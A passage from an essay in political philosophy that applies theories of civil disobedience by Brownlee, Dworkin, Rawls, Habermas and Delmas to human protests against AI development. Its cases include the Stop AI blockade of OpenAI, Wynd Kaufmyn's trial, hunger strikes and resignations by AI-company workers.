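Brownlee claims that people have a moral right to civil disobedience whatever their cause or regime. The right protects a person's interest in expressing her convictions, so it does not depend on her being correct. Smith asked whether a judge who punished a neo-Nazi for a restrained act of civil disobedience would owe him an apology. Brownlee accepts in her *Reply to Critics* that the judge would, though only for the punishment, and the apology would not excuse his cause.

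The right to civil disobedience can be overridden, and it covers only "suitably constrained" methods. Brownlee thinks punishing civil disobedients is at best wrong but justifiable, but she agrees with Smith that a modest fine need not interfere with the right if its known purpose is to recover the costs of the protest. On her view, AI protesters could have a right to stage a sit-in even if their forecasts turned out to be badly wrong. Their opponents would have the same right to disobey a law banning AI research.

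Daniel Weinstock, another critic, objects that well-functioning democracies are fragile and that people who break laws merely because they disagree with them are morally self-indulgent. He accepts that civil disobedients can perform a service, but only when they act as a last resort and raise an issue that legislators are not considering at all. Brownlee answers that a minority also needs "an adequately large microphone" for matters that legislators have noticed but neglected. By the end of 2026 Congress had a caucus on AI safety and bills to debate, so AI protesters would find it hard to meet Weinstock's standard. They could meet Brownlee's by showing that industry money still kept their side of the argument from being heard.

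Brownlee's answer is persuasive as a defence of some protest, since elected politicians do ignore inconvenient facts, but it gives weaker support for a right to break the law even when lawful speech is available. She ultimately bases that right on the respect due to people as expressive beings, and a critic can say that marches, letters and resignations already give them plenty of room to express themselves.

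### The demands of conviction and the Breen case

Brownlee applied her theory to climate protest in R v Breen, a case in British Columbia's Provincial Court involving the activists Howard Breen and Melanie Murray. Her *Expert Report* (Brownlee 2023) argues for a legal excuse based on the demands of conviction. A defendant who pleads an excuse concedes the offence and asks the court not to blame them for it, while one who pleads a justification claims that the act was right. The court accepted as evidence portions of her pages on the history, meaning and democratic value of civil disobedience, which come well before her argument for the excuse.

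Brownlee gives two grounds for the excuse. First, people run their own lives partly by acting on their deepest commitments, and they would have too little room to do so if every law, however trivial, took priority over those commitments. Second, being forced to act against their commitments harms people psychologically, since it can alienate them from themselves and weaken the practical judgement they need to obey good laws. Brownlee rejects the idea that conviction compels people to act, because it would portray a thoughtful protester as the victim of an obsession and favour the least reasonable defendants.

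The legal theorist Jeremy Horder developed a similar excuse for private objectors, such as people who refuse blood transfusions. He and Joseph Raz would not extend this kind of protection to civil disobedients, whose conduct they see as strategic and as a challenge to the legislature's authority. Brownlee replies that secret lawbreaking is strategic too, since the person plans how to avoid detection. She also doubts that legislators, who have to worry about lobbyists and elections, always understand an issue better than protesters do.

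Her reply about strategy is convincing. Her reply about democracy is incomplete, because the unreliability of legislators does not make protesters any more reliable. But an excuse does not require the protester to have better judgement than legislators. Someone like Kaufmyn, the convicted OpenAI blockader, could in principle seek an excuse without proving that AI endangers anyone, if her belief met a minimal standard of evidence. The fear that AI could cause human extinction easily meets that standard, since many specialists share it.

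### When civil disobedience is justified

A protester who says she did the right thing needs more than an excuse. The report on the Breen case sets three conditions for her: just cause, last resort and parsimony.

A just cause must concern urgent needs that people can't help having, including survival and basic freedoms. Protection from extinction plainly qualifies if the danger is real. Brownlee borrows three signs of a morally urgent situation from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah: the arguments against a practice are already well known, its supporters appeal to tradition or human nature instead of offering moral counterarguments, and they avoid uncomfortable facts. AI development fits these signs less well than slavery did, because its supporters do offer moral arguments, such as that AI might help to cure diseases.

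Brownlee's account of last resort is more favourable to AI protesters than Rawls's. She distinguishes absolute futility from relative futility. Splashing bucket after bucket of water on a burning house is relatively futile if it might eventually put the fire out, but only after the house was gone. Lawful politics is relatively futile when it responds more slowly than a crisis grows. On this test, disobedience might not have been premature even with a new Congress elected in November 2026, since Brownlee says a crisis can outrun the first "tiny shoots of political will".

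Climate protesters can point to measurements of how fast emissions and temperatures are rising, but AI protesters have to rely on the same disputed forecast they would need to invoke Rawls's exception for extreme cases.

Parsimony requires an act to be no more severe than averting the threat requires, and not significantly more severe than the threat itself. As with proportionality, comparing an act with the whole threat of extinction would rule out almost nothing. The limits must therefore come mainly from the requirement to use the mildest adequate means, along with Brownlee's insistence on restraint and reasoned appeal. She also says that parsimony limits powerful insiders more than outsiders, because insiders have easier ways to be effective. A senior researcher who can speak to the board would therefore find it harder to justify a blockade than a retired teacher would.

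### Refusing and resigning at AI companies

An engineer who objects to AI work can ask for another assignment, refuse openly, or resign, with or without saying why. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, studied how workers at Google and Microsoft had tried to influence their employers. A search of American newspapers up to March 2025 returned 11,859 articles. Two people screened them and found 154 relevant articles, which described 153 actions.

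Anonymous leaks and other whistleblowing to the media made up 22 per cent of the actions, quiet internal protests such as petitions another 22 per cent, and lawsuits 16 per cent. Quitting in protest and public demonstrations became more visible after 2015. The most common cause was pay and working conditions, at 28 per cent, while pro-Palestinian and anti-war causes together accounted for 14 per cent. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s. Newspapers miss most of what happens inside a company, though, so a worker who quietly declined a project would probably never be counted.

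Abdalla also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in activism to compare 37 possible actions. They saw four at a time and chose the most and least effective, then did the same for risk. An action's score was the share of times it was chosen as highest minus the share of times it was chosen as lowest. The group rated quitting in protest as much more effective than quitting quietly, and only slightly riskier. Only five people completed a full set of comparisons, so the scores show what a few activists believed and do not measure what resignations achieve.

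Jack Poulson, a senior scientist at Google, quit in 2018 and said publicly that his reason was a planned censored search engine for China, which he called a "forfeiture of our values". Jacob Coxon also gave a public reason when he left Anthropic in 2026. Because both men withdrew their labour and explained why, their resignations were, by Brownlee's conditions, better evidence of conviction than a silent transfer to another team would have been.

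Resigners like Coxon also make it harder to simply rank outside protesters above employees. An employee who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps a career, while a protester who never worked in AI gives up nothing by not building it. The employee may also know more about the systems. *Reply to Critics* quotes the philosopher C.A.J. Coady's point that people with relevant experience can understand an issue better than government decision makers do. If a resigner only repeats arguments that anyone can read, his departure mainly shows that he believes them, but if he explains what he saw, it can also be evidence about the danger.

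Staying can also be consistent, since an employee may think that her safety work makes a dangerous project less dangerous, or that her objections count for more inside the company. Brownlee adds in her book that the moral responsibilities of a role can conflict with its formal duties, and that the moral responsibilities should take priority. On this view, a safety tester should refuse if her manager tells her to approve a model she thinks is unsafe, because the point of her job is to protect people. Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer whom Abdalla discusses, takes a stricter view. He argues that anyone who works for a company complicit in wrongdoing is complicit too, even if their own project is harmless, and that organising from within doesn't excuse them indefinitely.

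Ibraheem's argument is strongest against someone who keeps promising to speak up and never does, and weaker against someone whose work actually reduces the danger. An employee who is on a work visa or has children to support may also have good reasons to leave without making a statement. Her silence deprives the public of what she knows, but it would be unfair to conclude that her conviction was insincere.

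### Does a hunger strike persuade or coerce?

In September 2025, Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and called on the company to stop developing more powerful AI. Refusing food is not in itself a crime, so the fast could be a lawful protest, and it kept nobody from working. But a person who risks his own life may make others feel they have to give in.

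Gandhi fasted repeatedly, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered hunger strikes coercive and violent. He thought that fasts of moral pressure, and fasts in the spirit of satyagraha ("truth-force"), were persuasive and non-violent. Coercion means interfering with people's choices to compel them to do something, whereas persuasion means engaging with them in the hope of changing their minds. Someone who gives in to a hunger striker because he can't bear to be responsible for a death has not been persuaded that the striker's cause is right.

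Irish republican prisoners went on hunger strike in 1980 to protest against Britain's withdrawal of their special status. They made a specific demand that the government could have granted. The strike was coercive, even though Margaret Thatcher refused to yield, because it forced ministers to choose between conceding and risking the prisoners' deaths.

Reichstadter had much less leverage. He was asking Anthropic to abandon its central business, and no one could reasonably expect it to do so just to save him. His fast was more likely to work by making employees wonder why a man would go hungry outside their office, which is closer to Gandhi's moral pressure. Callender's fast in November 2026 was more mixed, because he wanted both to pressure the company and to win over the public.

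Brownlee writes that violence against oneself can be "an eloquent statement" of a dissenter's frustration and the issue's importance. A hunger strike meets her condition of non-evasion, but whether it meets her condition of dialogue depends on its terms. If the hunger striker asks for a meeting or sets an end date, the company can answer him and still disagree. If he vows to starve until the company stops its work, he leaves it nothing to discuss, and the threat becomes more coercive as his health fails.

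## Blockades and occupations: persuading people or forcing them

A hunger strike can only work by affecting the feelings of the people who run a company, whereas a blockade physically keeps them or their staff out of a building. Some philosophers think civil disobedients should only try to change minds. Martin Luther King Jr. and many later activists thought it was also acceptable to apply pressure, provided they hurt nobody.

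### Coercion and persuasion

Protesters can coerce people without using violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of environmental activists who coerce a company by occupying land to delay its oil pipeline. A boycott can also be coercive if the lost revenue seriously damages a business.

One way to tell coercion from persuasion is to ask what happens if the other person listens and still disagrees. An executive who is unconvinced by a protester's leaflet can go back to work, but an effective blockade keeps him out of his office whether or not he is convinced.

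David Lefkowitz and Kimberley Brownlee both limit civil disobedients to persuasion. Lefkowitz treats civil disobedience as a kind of political participation that gives people who lost a vote another chance to make their case. If they force the result they want, they take the decision away from fellow citizens whose opinions should count as much as theirs. Brownlee argues that protesters who offer people arguments should treat them as able to judge those arguments, and that protesters stop doing this once they try to compel them.

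Black residents of Montgomery boycotted the city's segregated buses for more than a year in 1955 and 1956, and white opponents retaliated with violence. King concluded that persuasion alone was too weak, because a comfortable majority could ignore appeals to its conscience for as long as it liked. He wrote that non-violent coercion "always brings tension to the surface". In his "Letter from a Birmingham Jail" he said that direct action should create a situation "so crisis packed that it will inevitably open the door to negotiation". Pressure forced people to pay attention, and the protesters' discipline under attack was meant to shame those people into changing their minds.

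King was right that pressure and persuasion can work together, but his argument supports forcing an opponent to negotiate more strongly than it supports dictating the outcome. He also spoke for people whom Alabama had largely shut out of voting. Lefkowitz's worry about overriding fellow citizens has little force where those citizens have denied the protesters an equal say. Americans who oppose AI development can vote, so they need a different justification for coercion.

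### Dworkin's three kinds of disobedience

In 1979 NATO decided to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Protesters camped outside the air base at Greenham Common in England and sat down in front of military bases in West Germany. In *Can We Disobey in Democracy*, Cervera Marzal lists the West German missile dispute among six events that each set off a wave of writing about civil disobedience. Ronald Dworkin contributed to the writing on this dispute with "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest", which he wrote for a 1983 conference of the German Social Democratic Party in Bonn and included in *A Matter of Principle* (1985).

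People tend to judge a protest by its cause, and so to judge the blockade by what they think of the missiles. Dworkin looked for a "working theory" that supporters and opponents of the missiles could both accept. He set aside who was right about the missiles and asked what kind of conviction the protesters had and how they hoped to get their way.

Some people break the law because obeying it would violate their conscience. Dworkin called this integrity-based disobedience. His examples include a Northerner before the American Civil War who refuses to hand over a runaway slave, and a child of Jehovah's Witnesses who refuses to salute the flag. Such people can't be expected to campaign for a new law first, because once the Northerner has handed over the slave, a later repeal won't undo that.

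Justice-based disobedience opposes a policy that the protester thinks is unjust, typically because a majority is pursuing its own interests at the expense of other people's rights. Dworkin put the civil rights sit-ins and much of the protest against the Vietnam War in this group. These protesters want to change what other people do, so he held them to stricter conditions. They must first try ordinary politics, and they must not break the law if that is likely to make the injustice worse.

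Policy-based disobedience opposes a decision that the protester thinks is unwise or dangerous for everyone, including the majority that supports it. Dworkin thought most of the missile protesters were practicing this kind of disobedience. As he understood them, they believed the majority had made a terrible mistake about its own safety, not that it was oppressing anyone.

### Persuasive and non-persuasive strategies

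Dworkin also divided protests by strategy. A persuasive strategy tries to make the majority listen to an argument, in the hope that it will change its mind. A non-persuasive strategy tries to make a policy so burdensome that the majority gives it up even though it still thinks the policy is right. The burden may be mild, such as the embarrassment of having to jail respectable people. It may also be traffic jams, lost money, offices that can't function or, at worst, fear.

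He found persuasive, justice-based disobedience the easiest to defend because it leaves the final decision with the majority and appeals to principles that the majority claims to hold. He also accepted non-persuasive disobedience against injustice, but only if the injustice is deep and there is no realistic hope of ending it soon through politics or persuasive protest. The methods must also be non-violent, have a reasonable prospect of success and be unlikely to backfire.

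He found non-persuasive disobedience against a mere policy the hardest kind to defend. Suppose a town votes to build a dam that a minority expects to burst. If the flood would destroy only the minority's houses, they can say that the majority is sacrificing them, which no vote entitles it to do. If the flood would destroy every house in town, the majority is risking its own homes too, so the minority's complaint is that their neighbours have misjudged the danger. If they then block the building site until the town gives up, they impose their own judgement on the sort of question that a vote is supposed to settle. To justify this, they have to claim that they know better than the majority what is good for the majority.

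Dworkin was more open to policy-based protest that only tries to persuade, but he doubted that trespassing at a base would help anyone think about missiles. Whether new missiles would deter an attack or provoke one was a complicated question, and a sit-in gave people no new information about it. He thought the protesters' actions resembled blackmail to the extent that they wanted to raise the cost of the missiles. He wrote that anyone who disagreed had "the burden of showing how a working theory could accept it".

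Richard Norman replied to Dworkin in *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, which has the same title as Dworkin's essay. Norman welcomed Dworkin's attempt to find a working theory, because philosophers usually say only that disobedience may be justified when the issue is serious enough and other methods have failed, which leaves the practical questions open. But he rejected Dworkin's conclusion about the missiles.

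Critics have at least two good replies to Dworkin. First, nuclear deterrence threatens to kill millions of foreign civilians. A protester who objects to that threat is accusing her government of injustice, even if she also thinks the missiles endanger her own country. Second, people sitting in front of a base could not have stopped the missiles, and most of them must have known it. They were trying to get attention. If the inconvenience they caused makes their protest blackmail, then the lunch-counter sit-ins were blackmail too, because they cost restaurants money. Dworkin's distinction survives the second reply only if he judges strategies by how protesters expect to succeed, rather than by whether they cause trouble along the way.

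### Habermas on decisions that cannot be reversed

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more sympathetic to the missile protesters. In an essay published in German in 1983 and in English as Habermas (1985), he defended civil disobedience as a way of upholding democratic principles. Some West German politicians and lawyers regarded every sit-down blockade as an attack on the constitutional state. Habermas thought a democracy should be able to tolerate such protests, because a law can be passed correctly and still be illegitimate. Thomassen, in *Civil Disobedience within the Limits of Deliberative Reason Alone*, quotes his view that a confident democracy treats civil disobedience as a "normalized—because necessary—component of its political culture".

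Habermas also questioned whether a simple majority in parliament had enough authority to commit a country to a nuclear strategy that might destroy it. He reasoned that people who lose a vote have good reason to accept the result partly because they may win the next one and reverse it, and that this reason disappears if the decision can't be undone.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate these missiles, so the decision to station them turned out to be reversible, though a nuclear war in the meantime would not have been. Similarly, a government can order a company to stop training an AI model, and Congress can tighten a weak law. But extinction would be permanent, and so, for practical purposes, would the release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy. Habermas's doubt therefore applies to particular steps more than to AI development in general.

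The usual reply is that people who block a base because they believe a majority has no right to make an irreversible decision are making that decision themselves, with even less authority than parliament had. Doing nothing can also have permanent effects. If advanced AI would have produced a cure for a disease, lifting a ban on it won't help the patients who died while the ban was in force. So a rule that lets anyone veto an irreversible decision would give both sides a veto.

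Habermas can avoid much of this objection, because he did not want protesters to decide the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw civil disobedience as a symbolic way of asking the majority to reconsider what is just. If simple majorities lack the authority to take irreversible risks, the natural remedy is a more demanding procedure, such as a referendum or a two-thirds vote. Protesters can break the law to demand that procedure, but the argument does not justify closing a laboratory in the meantime.

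Company executives, who are a small minority themselves, already make many of the important decisions about AI. This strengthens the case for a public decision, but it doesn't show that a dozen protesters should replace the executives.

### The blockade of OpenAI on 22 February 2025

Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on advanced AI, repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors in San Francisco between October 2024 and February 2025. Stop AI (2025) invited people to a "legal protest" at the company's headquarters on 22 February, and 72 registered. The organisers demanded that the US government close OpenAI and ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI smarter than all human experts in every technical field. They also called for an FBI investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The county medical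 examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

Stop AI had announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* (2025). At the entrance, co-founder Guido Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a right to take non-violent action against an imminent threat to their lives, then chained and locked the front doors. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* (2025) reports that the company's offices were closed that day.

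The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business after Chaining Doors* (2026) summarises the prosecution's evidence. The protesters, including Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, sat down in front of the chained doors. OpenAI called the emergency number and asked for their removal. Police told them they were on private property and could continue their protest if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

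### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Stop AI's other co-founder, Sam Kirchner, with misdemeanours. All three admitted to KQED that they had prevented business at OpenAI. They said they were going to trial to draw attention to their cause, and Stop AI predicted that theirs would be the first jury ever to consider the threat of extinction. Kirchner missed a hearing in November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Kaufmyn became the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco.

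On the morning Kaufmyn's trial was due to begin, about 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference outside City Hall. Only one news outlet came, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn said that she was willing to accept the consequences and was "just focused on getting the message out". Her defence team had served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but a court cancelled it. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley AI researcher, testified for her.

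The jury rejected her plea of necessity and convicted her of all four charges. The District Attorney announced the verdicts on 9 June 2026:

- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
- refusing to disperse at a riot.

The last charge sounds more dramatic than the event was. The California law also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after an order to leave, and prosecutors described no rioting or injuries in their account of the evidence. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins nevertheless said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". A chained exit could be dangerous in a fire if anyone were inside, but Jenkins did not claim in her statement that this protest put anyone in that danger.

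Kaufmyn told reporters that the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony, and left her "disappointed in humans". But the jurors could have agreed with Russell that AI is dangerous and still doubted that chaining a door was a permissible response.

The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said she would serve only seven because each day served counted as two. According to Gazetteer SF, the court also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She reported to jail on 14 August.

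Mishaan also said that the judge, Michael Begert, had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", meaning free speech protections. However, Democracy Now! (2026) still listed the charge among Kaufmyn's convictions in August. A dismissal would make legal sense because California's law on interfering with a business exempts activity that the federal or state constitution protects. The trespassing conviction could stand because free speech does not normally include a right to stay on someone else's property. If the lawyer's account is right, the court punished Kaufmyn for where she sat and for refusing to leave, not for putting pressure on a business.

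### Was the chained door a message or an attempt to stop the work?

The police offered to let Kaufmyn protest on the pavement, a few feet away, and she refused. Her refusal could mean that she wanted to keep the door shut, since she could have sent a message from the pavement. But it could also mean that she expected people to take more notice of an arrest. Civil disobedients regularly turn down such offers, because a protester who moves when the police ask her to is no longer breaking the law.

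Stop AI's statements suggest that it wanted to stop the work. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the protesters were going to lock the doors and "try to prevent them from building that AGI system". Stop AI later quoted him in a notice for a press conference as saying that they had a legal and moral obligation to stop OpenAI. In its press release for the first blockade, in October 2024, the group even claimed that a few people could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres.

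One of the organisers qualified that claim in the commentary accompanying the release, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). He expected a small blockade to annoy OpenAI and draw public attention, and thought that many communities would have to act together before AI development stopped. He also described the blockades as a signal to worried members of the public that they could speak out. But the plan was to keep returning until a court held the protesters in custody, and then to plead necessity. He hoped that winning would leave them legally free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances.

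The timing, however, suggests an attempt to persuade rather than force, since locking an office on a Saturday, when it is closed, is a poor way to stop people from working. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and had led to Altman's subpoena, but he did not claim that they had delayed a model. Kaufmyn's punishment also drew far more notice than the press conference before her trial. ynet in Israel and NDTV (2026) in India both covered her jailing.

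The February protest was therefore mainly a message, though it was part of a campaign that aimed to become coercive. The protesters said they wanted to stop OpenAI's work, and presumably meant it, but they were too few to do so. Their small numbers made the blockade less harmful but did not make its declared purpose any more persuasive.

German courts have faced a similar question, because the crime of coercion in German law requires force or a threat. In 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that people who merely sit in a road do not use force in this sense. In 2001 it upheld the convictions of protesters who had chained themselves across the entrance to the site of a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, because the chain created a physical barrier beyond their presence. The distinction also makes moral sense, because a driver stopped by people sitting in the road has to decide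 whether to hurt them, while a chain stops him whatever he decides. The protesters at OpenAI's doors used both methods.

### How Rawls and Dworkin would classify the blockade

The blockade meets most of Rawls's definition of civil disobedience. The protesters acted openly, gave their reasons and had announced that some of them would risk arrest, although the invitation to a "legal protest" was misleading. Nobody reported an injury. Rawls also requires fidelity to law, which Kaufmyn showed by standing trial and going to jail. Kirchner's failure to appear in court fits that requirement badly.

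The chain is harder to fit in because Rawls warned about interfering with other people's liberties. A symbolic lock on an empty office interferes very little, but blocking the doors every working day until OpenAI closed would be much closer to militant resistance, even if the protesters were polite.

Dworkin classifies disobedience first by the protesters' convictions. Nobody was making Kaufmyn build AI, so her disobedience was not integrity-based. Her main reason was that "the existence of every human life on Earth" was at stake. Dworkin would probably call that reason policy-based, because the danger is to everyone, including the people creating it. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supported her, made a different complaint, that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was accusing them of wronging people by endangering them without permission, which makes the protest justice-based.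 Krueger also suggested that Kaufmyn might become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". That comparison depends on the protest being justice-based, because Parks was opposing an injustice to Black passengers, not a transport policy that was bad for everybody.

Rawls and Dworkin disagree about the blockade in three ways:

1. **Form and purpose.** Rawls's definition depends largely on how people protest. On that basis the Saturday sit-in was at least close to civil disobedience. Dworkin gives more weight to how they hoped to succeed. If they wanted to make AI development too costly to continue, their good manners would not rescue a policy-based protest from his strongest objection.
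2. **Punishment.** Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail counts in her favour on Rawls's account, as evidence of fidelity to law. Dworkin did not think that civil disobedience has to end in punishment. If a protest can achieve its purpose without it, he thought, everyone is usually better off.
3. **Coercion against injustice.** If exposing people to the risk of extinction is a deep injustice, Dworkin's theory is the more permissive of the two. He allowed non-violent pressure against such injustices when politics and persuasion offered no realistic hope. Rawls would put sustained coercion outside civil disobedience and judge it as a more militant form of resistance.

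Rawls's preference for claims about justice has also drawn criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that protesters may defend other legitimate values, such as security. A critic who agrees could take Kaufmyn's protest seriously as civil disobedience even though she was worried about safety, but Kaufmyn would still have to show that the danger justified a blockade.

Dworkin's objection to coercion also needs adjusting, because he was writing about a parliament's decision and Stop AI blocked a company. Forcing OpenAI to close one project would not overturn a vote. The group's press release claimed majority support, citing a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI. But the organiser who commented on it admitted that choosing an answer in a poll takes little commitment, and he did not expect most Americans to feel strongly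 yet. Majority support in a poll also doesn't give a particular group the authority to enforce the result. The respondents wanted regulators to act, which supports pressing the government for a law more than locking a company's doors.

### The occupation of OpenAI's Washington office

On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington. The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, had just trained student activists together with QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. More than 30 people joined the occupation, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site. Sunrise said that police arrested 13 of them after two hours.

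The students complained about jobs, water and political money. They carried a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and signs reading "OpenAI Bought My Senator". Raya Gupta, one of the organisers, said that her generation had no guarantee of work after college or of clean drinking water, and feared that people would lose political power as technology companies kept buying elections. Common Dreams reported that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, was projected to spend $200 million on the midterms.

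In both protests, a small group occupied OpenAI's property, hurt nobody and waited for the police. The Washington group used no chain, but it interrupted a working day. Both protests look like civil disobedience on Rawls's definition, or something close to it. They differed mainly in what the protesters were objecting to.

The complaint about political money is the best candidate for justice-based disobedience. Rawls included political liberty among the equal basic liberties, and he worried that wealth could make it worth much less to poor citizens than to rich ones. If a company can buy influence that ordinary voters can't match, the voters have a complaint about unfair treatment. They don't need to predict what superintelligence will do, because the industry is already spending the money. Their opponents can answer that the spending is legal, that American courts treat much of it as protected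 speech, and that donating to a senator doesn't prove the donor bought influence. These are reasons to doubt that the spending is unjust, but the complaint is still about justice rather than policy.

Objections about jobs are harder to classify. If AI makes the whole country poorer, the objection is policy-based, but if it makes shareholders richer by putting young workers out of a job, those workers may have a complaint of injustice. Even so, Rawls would usually leave disputes about economic distribution to ordinary politics. Whether an objection about water is one of justice or policy also depends on the facts. Residents of a town that loses its supply to a data centre serving distant customers can say that other people are sacrificing their interests, while a general worry about national water use is closer to policy.

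The place also suited the message, because OpenAI tries to influence legislators from its lobbying office and a passer-by could easily connect the occupation with the complaint about political money. Nobody could expect two hours in a lobby to end the company's lobbying, and the organisers were urging elected officials to reject the industry's money. On Dworkin's account, that part of the protest could count as persuasive and justice-based, the combination he found easiest to defend. The San Francisco blockade, with its talk of preventing AGI, is closer to the combination he found hardest to defend.

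Dworkin's categories distinguish people whom a majority is wronging from people who think the majority is making a mistake at its own expense. They do not rank causes by how much is at stake, so, odd as it seems, a student worried about campaign spending could have a better case for disobedience than a retired teacher who thinks that everyone may die. But extinction would also kill people who had no say. Children can't vote, and most of the people whom American AI companies may endanger live in other countries. Stop AI could therefore present part of its case as justice-based by speaking for those people. To justify coercion, it would still have to show that politics and persuasion offered no realistic hope and that blocking doors had a reasonable prospect of protecting anyone.

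## Delmas's case for uncivil disobedience

Wynd Kaufmyn blocked OpenAI's doors openly and went to jail for it. Other people who break the law on principle hide their identities, run from the police or set out to offend. In *A Duty to Resist*, Candice Delmas (2018) defends some of them. She argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law are also reasons to resist injustice, and that they sometimes favour resisting it uncivilly.

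### What makes an act uncivil

Delmas thinks civil disobedients follow four norms: they act openly, use no violence, submit to arrest and punishment, and treat their audience with respect. She considers principled lawbreaking uncivil if it violates any one of these, so uncivil disobedience need not be violent. In HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021), she complains that theorists apply evidence about violent protest to acts that are merely secret, evasive or offensive.

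Delmas gives her main examples in a chapter of *Protest and Dissent* (2020), edited by Melissa Schwartzberg. British suffragettes smashed shop windows, cut telephone wires and burned post boxes to win the vote. Sanctuary workers feed and shelter migrants who lack legal status, and sometimes help them cross borders. During the Arab Spring, the hacker collective Anonymous overloaded Tunisian government websites to support pro-democracy activists. The suffragettes wanted publicity, whereas sanctuary workers mainly want to keep migrants safe and may hope to keep their help secret.

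Sympathisers often call such acts civil disobedience, which associates the acts with Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King Jr. Some philosophers have widened the definition to cover them. Brownlee's definition can include sabotage. Robin Celikates, who sees disobedience as a way for citizens to exercise democratic power, counts Anonymous as civil although its members hide their identities and act partly for fun.

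Delmas has two objections to widening the definition of "civil". Most people don't use the word that way, so an opponent can easily reject the label, and the argument becomes a dispute about definitions. The wider definition also misdescribes activists who wanted to be defiant, such as the suffragette leader Emmeline Pankhurst, who called herself a "soldier" in a "civil war" against the state. In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience* (2019), the philosopher Ten-Herng Lai adds that redefinition can become circular. People who call an act civil because they think it justified can't then justify it by calling it civil.

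William Scheuerman, a political theorist, objects that "uncivil" is only a leftover category that groups leaks with riots. Delmas agrees that these acts have little in common, but replies that each type needs its own defence. That seems the better approach, because someone who admits that her act was uncivil still has to justify it.

### Four reasons to obey, and to resist

Delmas asks when disobedience is a duty, whereas philosophers usually ask when it is permissible. Her question is closer to the way many activists have talked. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of her book *A Duty to Resist* notes that Thoreau, Gandhi and King tended to describe resistance as something they had to do. Delmas takes four common grounds for the duty to obey the law and asks what each requires when the law, or the society it upholds, is unjust.

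Rawls's natural duty of justice is to support just institutions and to help create them where they are missing, if the personal burden is reasonable. In his Crooked Timber review of Delmas's book, the philosopher Chris Bertram explains that this duty requires people to reform or replace seriously unjust institutions. Covert acts can serve this purpose. Delmas thinks Daniel Ellsberg strengthened the rule of law when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed war crimes in Southeast Asia and official deception at home.

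**Fairness.** The argument from fair play covers only fair schemes. A member of an extortion racket does wrong by doing his share, even if the other members do theirs. Delmas argues that citizens who willingly comply with laws that benefit them by exploiting others commit the same sort of wrong as free riders. Bertram takes her to mean that these citizens should stop profiting from the arrangement and work to put things right for its victims.

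**The duty to rescue.** Christopher Wellman bases the duty to obey the law on the Samaritan duty, which requires people to rescue others from great peril when this places little burden on the rescuer. Life without a state would be dangerous for everyone, and each citizen's obedience is a small share of the joint effort that prevents this danger. Yet states sometimes forbid rescue, for instance by banning help to undocumented migrants who may die in the Arizona desert. The Samaritan duty then favours breaking the law in secret, because a volunteer who announced her route would lead the police to the people she was hiding.

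**Political membership.** Some philosophers think that belonging to a political community brings obligations, much as belonging to a family does. Delmas replies that members also owe one another equal standing. The suffragettes lived under laws they had no part in choosing, and they asserted their standing by storming legislative assemblies. Bertram found this ground the hardest to grasp and suspects that it is two separate grounds. One protects people whose community denies them the status of members, and the other protects anyone treated as less than human, whether or not they belong to the community.

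These duties could be very demanding. Bertram reads some of them as letting people choose which causes to take up and when to act, while others require immediate action. For example, a passenger who sees racial abuse on a bus should step in right away if she can do so without serious danger.

Several critics doubt that the principles philosophers use to support obedience can also ground a duty to disobey. *Getting the duty to resist right* (2023) objects to this derivation. Michael Sevel, reviewing the book for Rutgers, finds that Delmas describes the connection in several ways. He thinks it would be a dramatic result if the traditional theories already contained duties to resist. Delmas has said that her account could be either an alternative to the duty to obey or an extension of it, according to LSE (2019).

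Suppose people should stop at red lights because stopping saves lives. A driver with a dying passenger and an empty road ahead no longer has that reason to stop, so she may drive on. It takes more argument to show that she must, and still more to show that a bystander should disable the light. Similarly, Delmas has to show in each case that disobedience would serve the underlying value better than the alternatives, without doing unacceptable harm. She can do this most easily for rescue in the desert, where the law prohibits what the duty requires.

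### Her limits on uncivil acts

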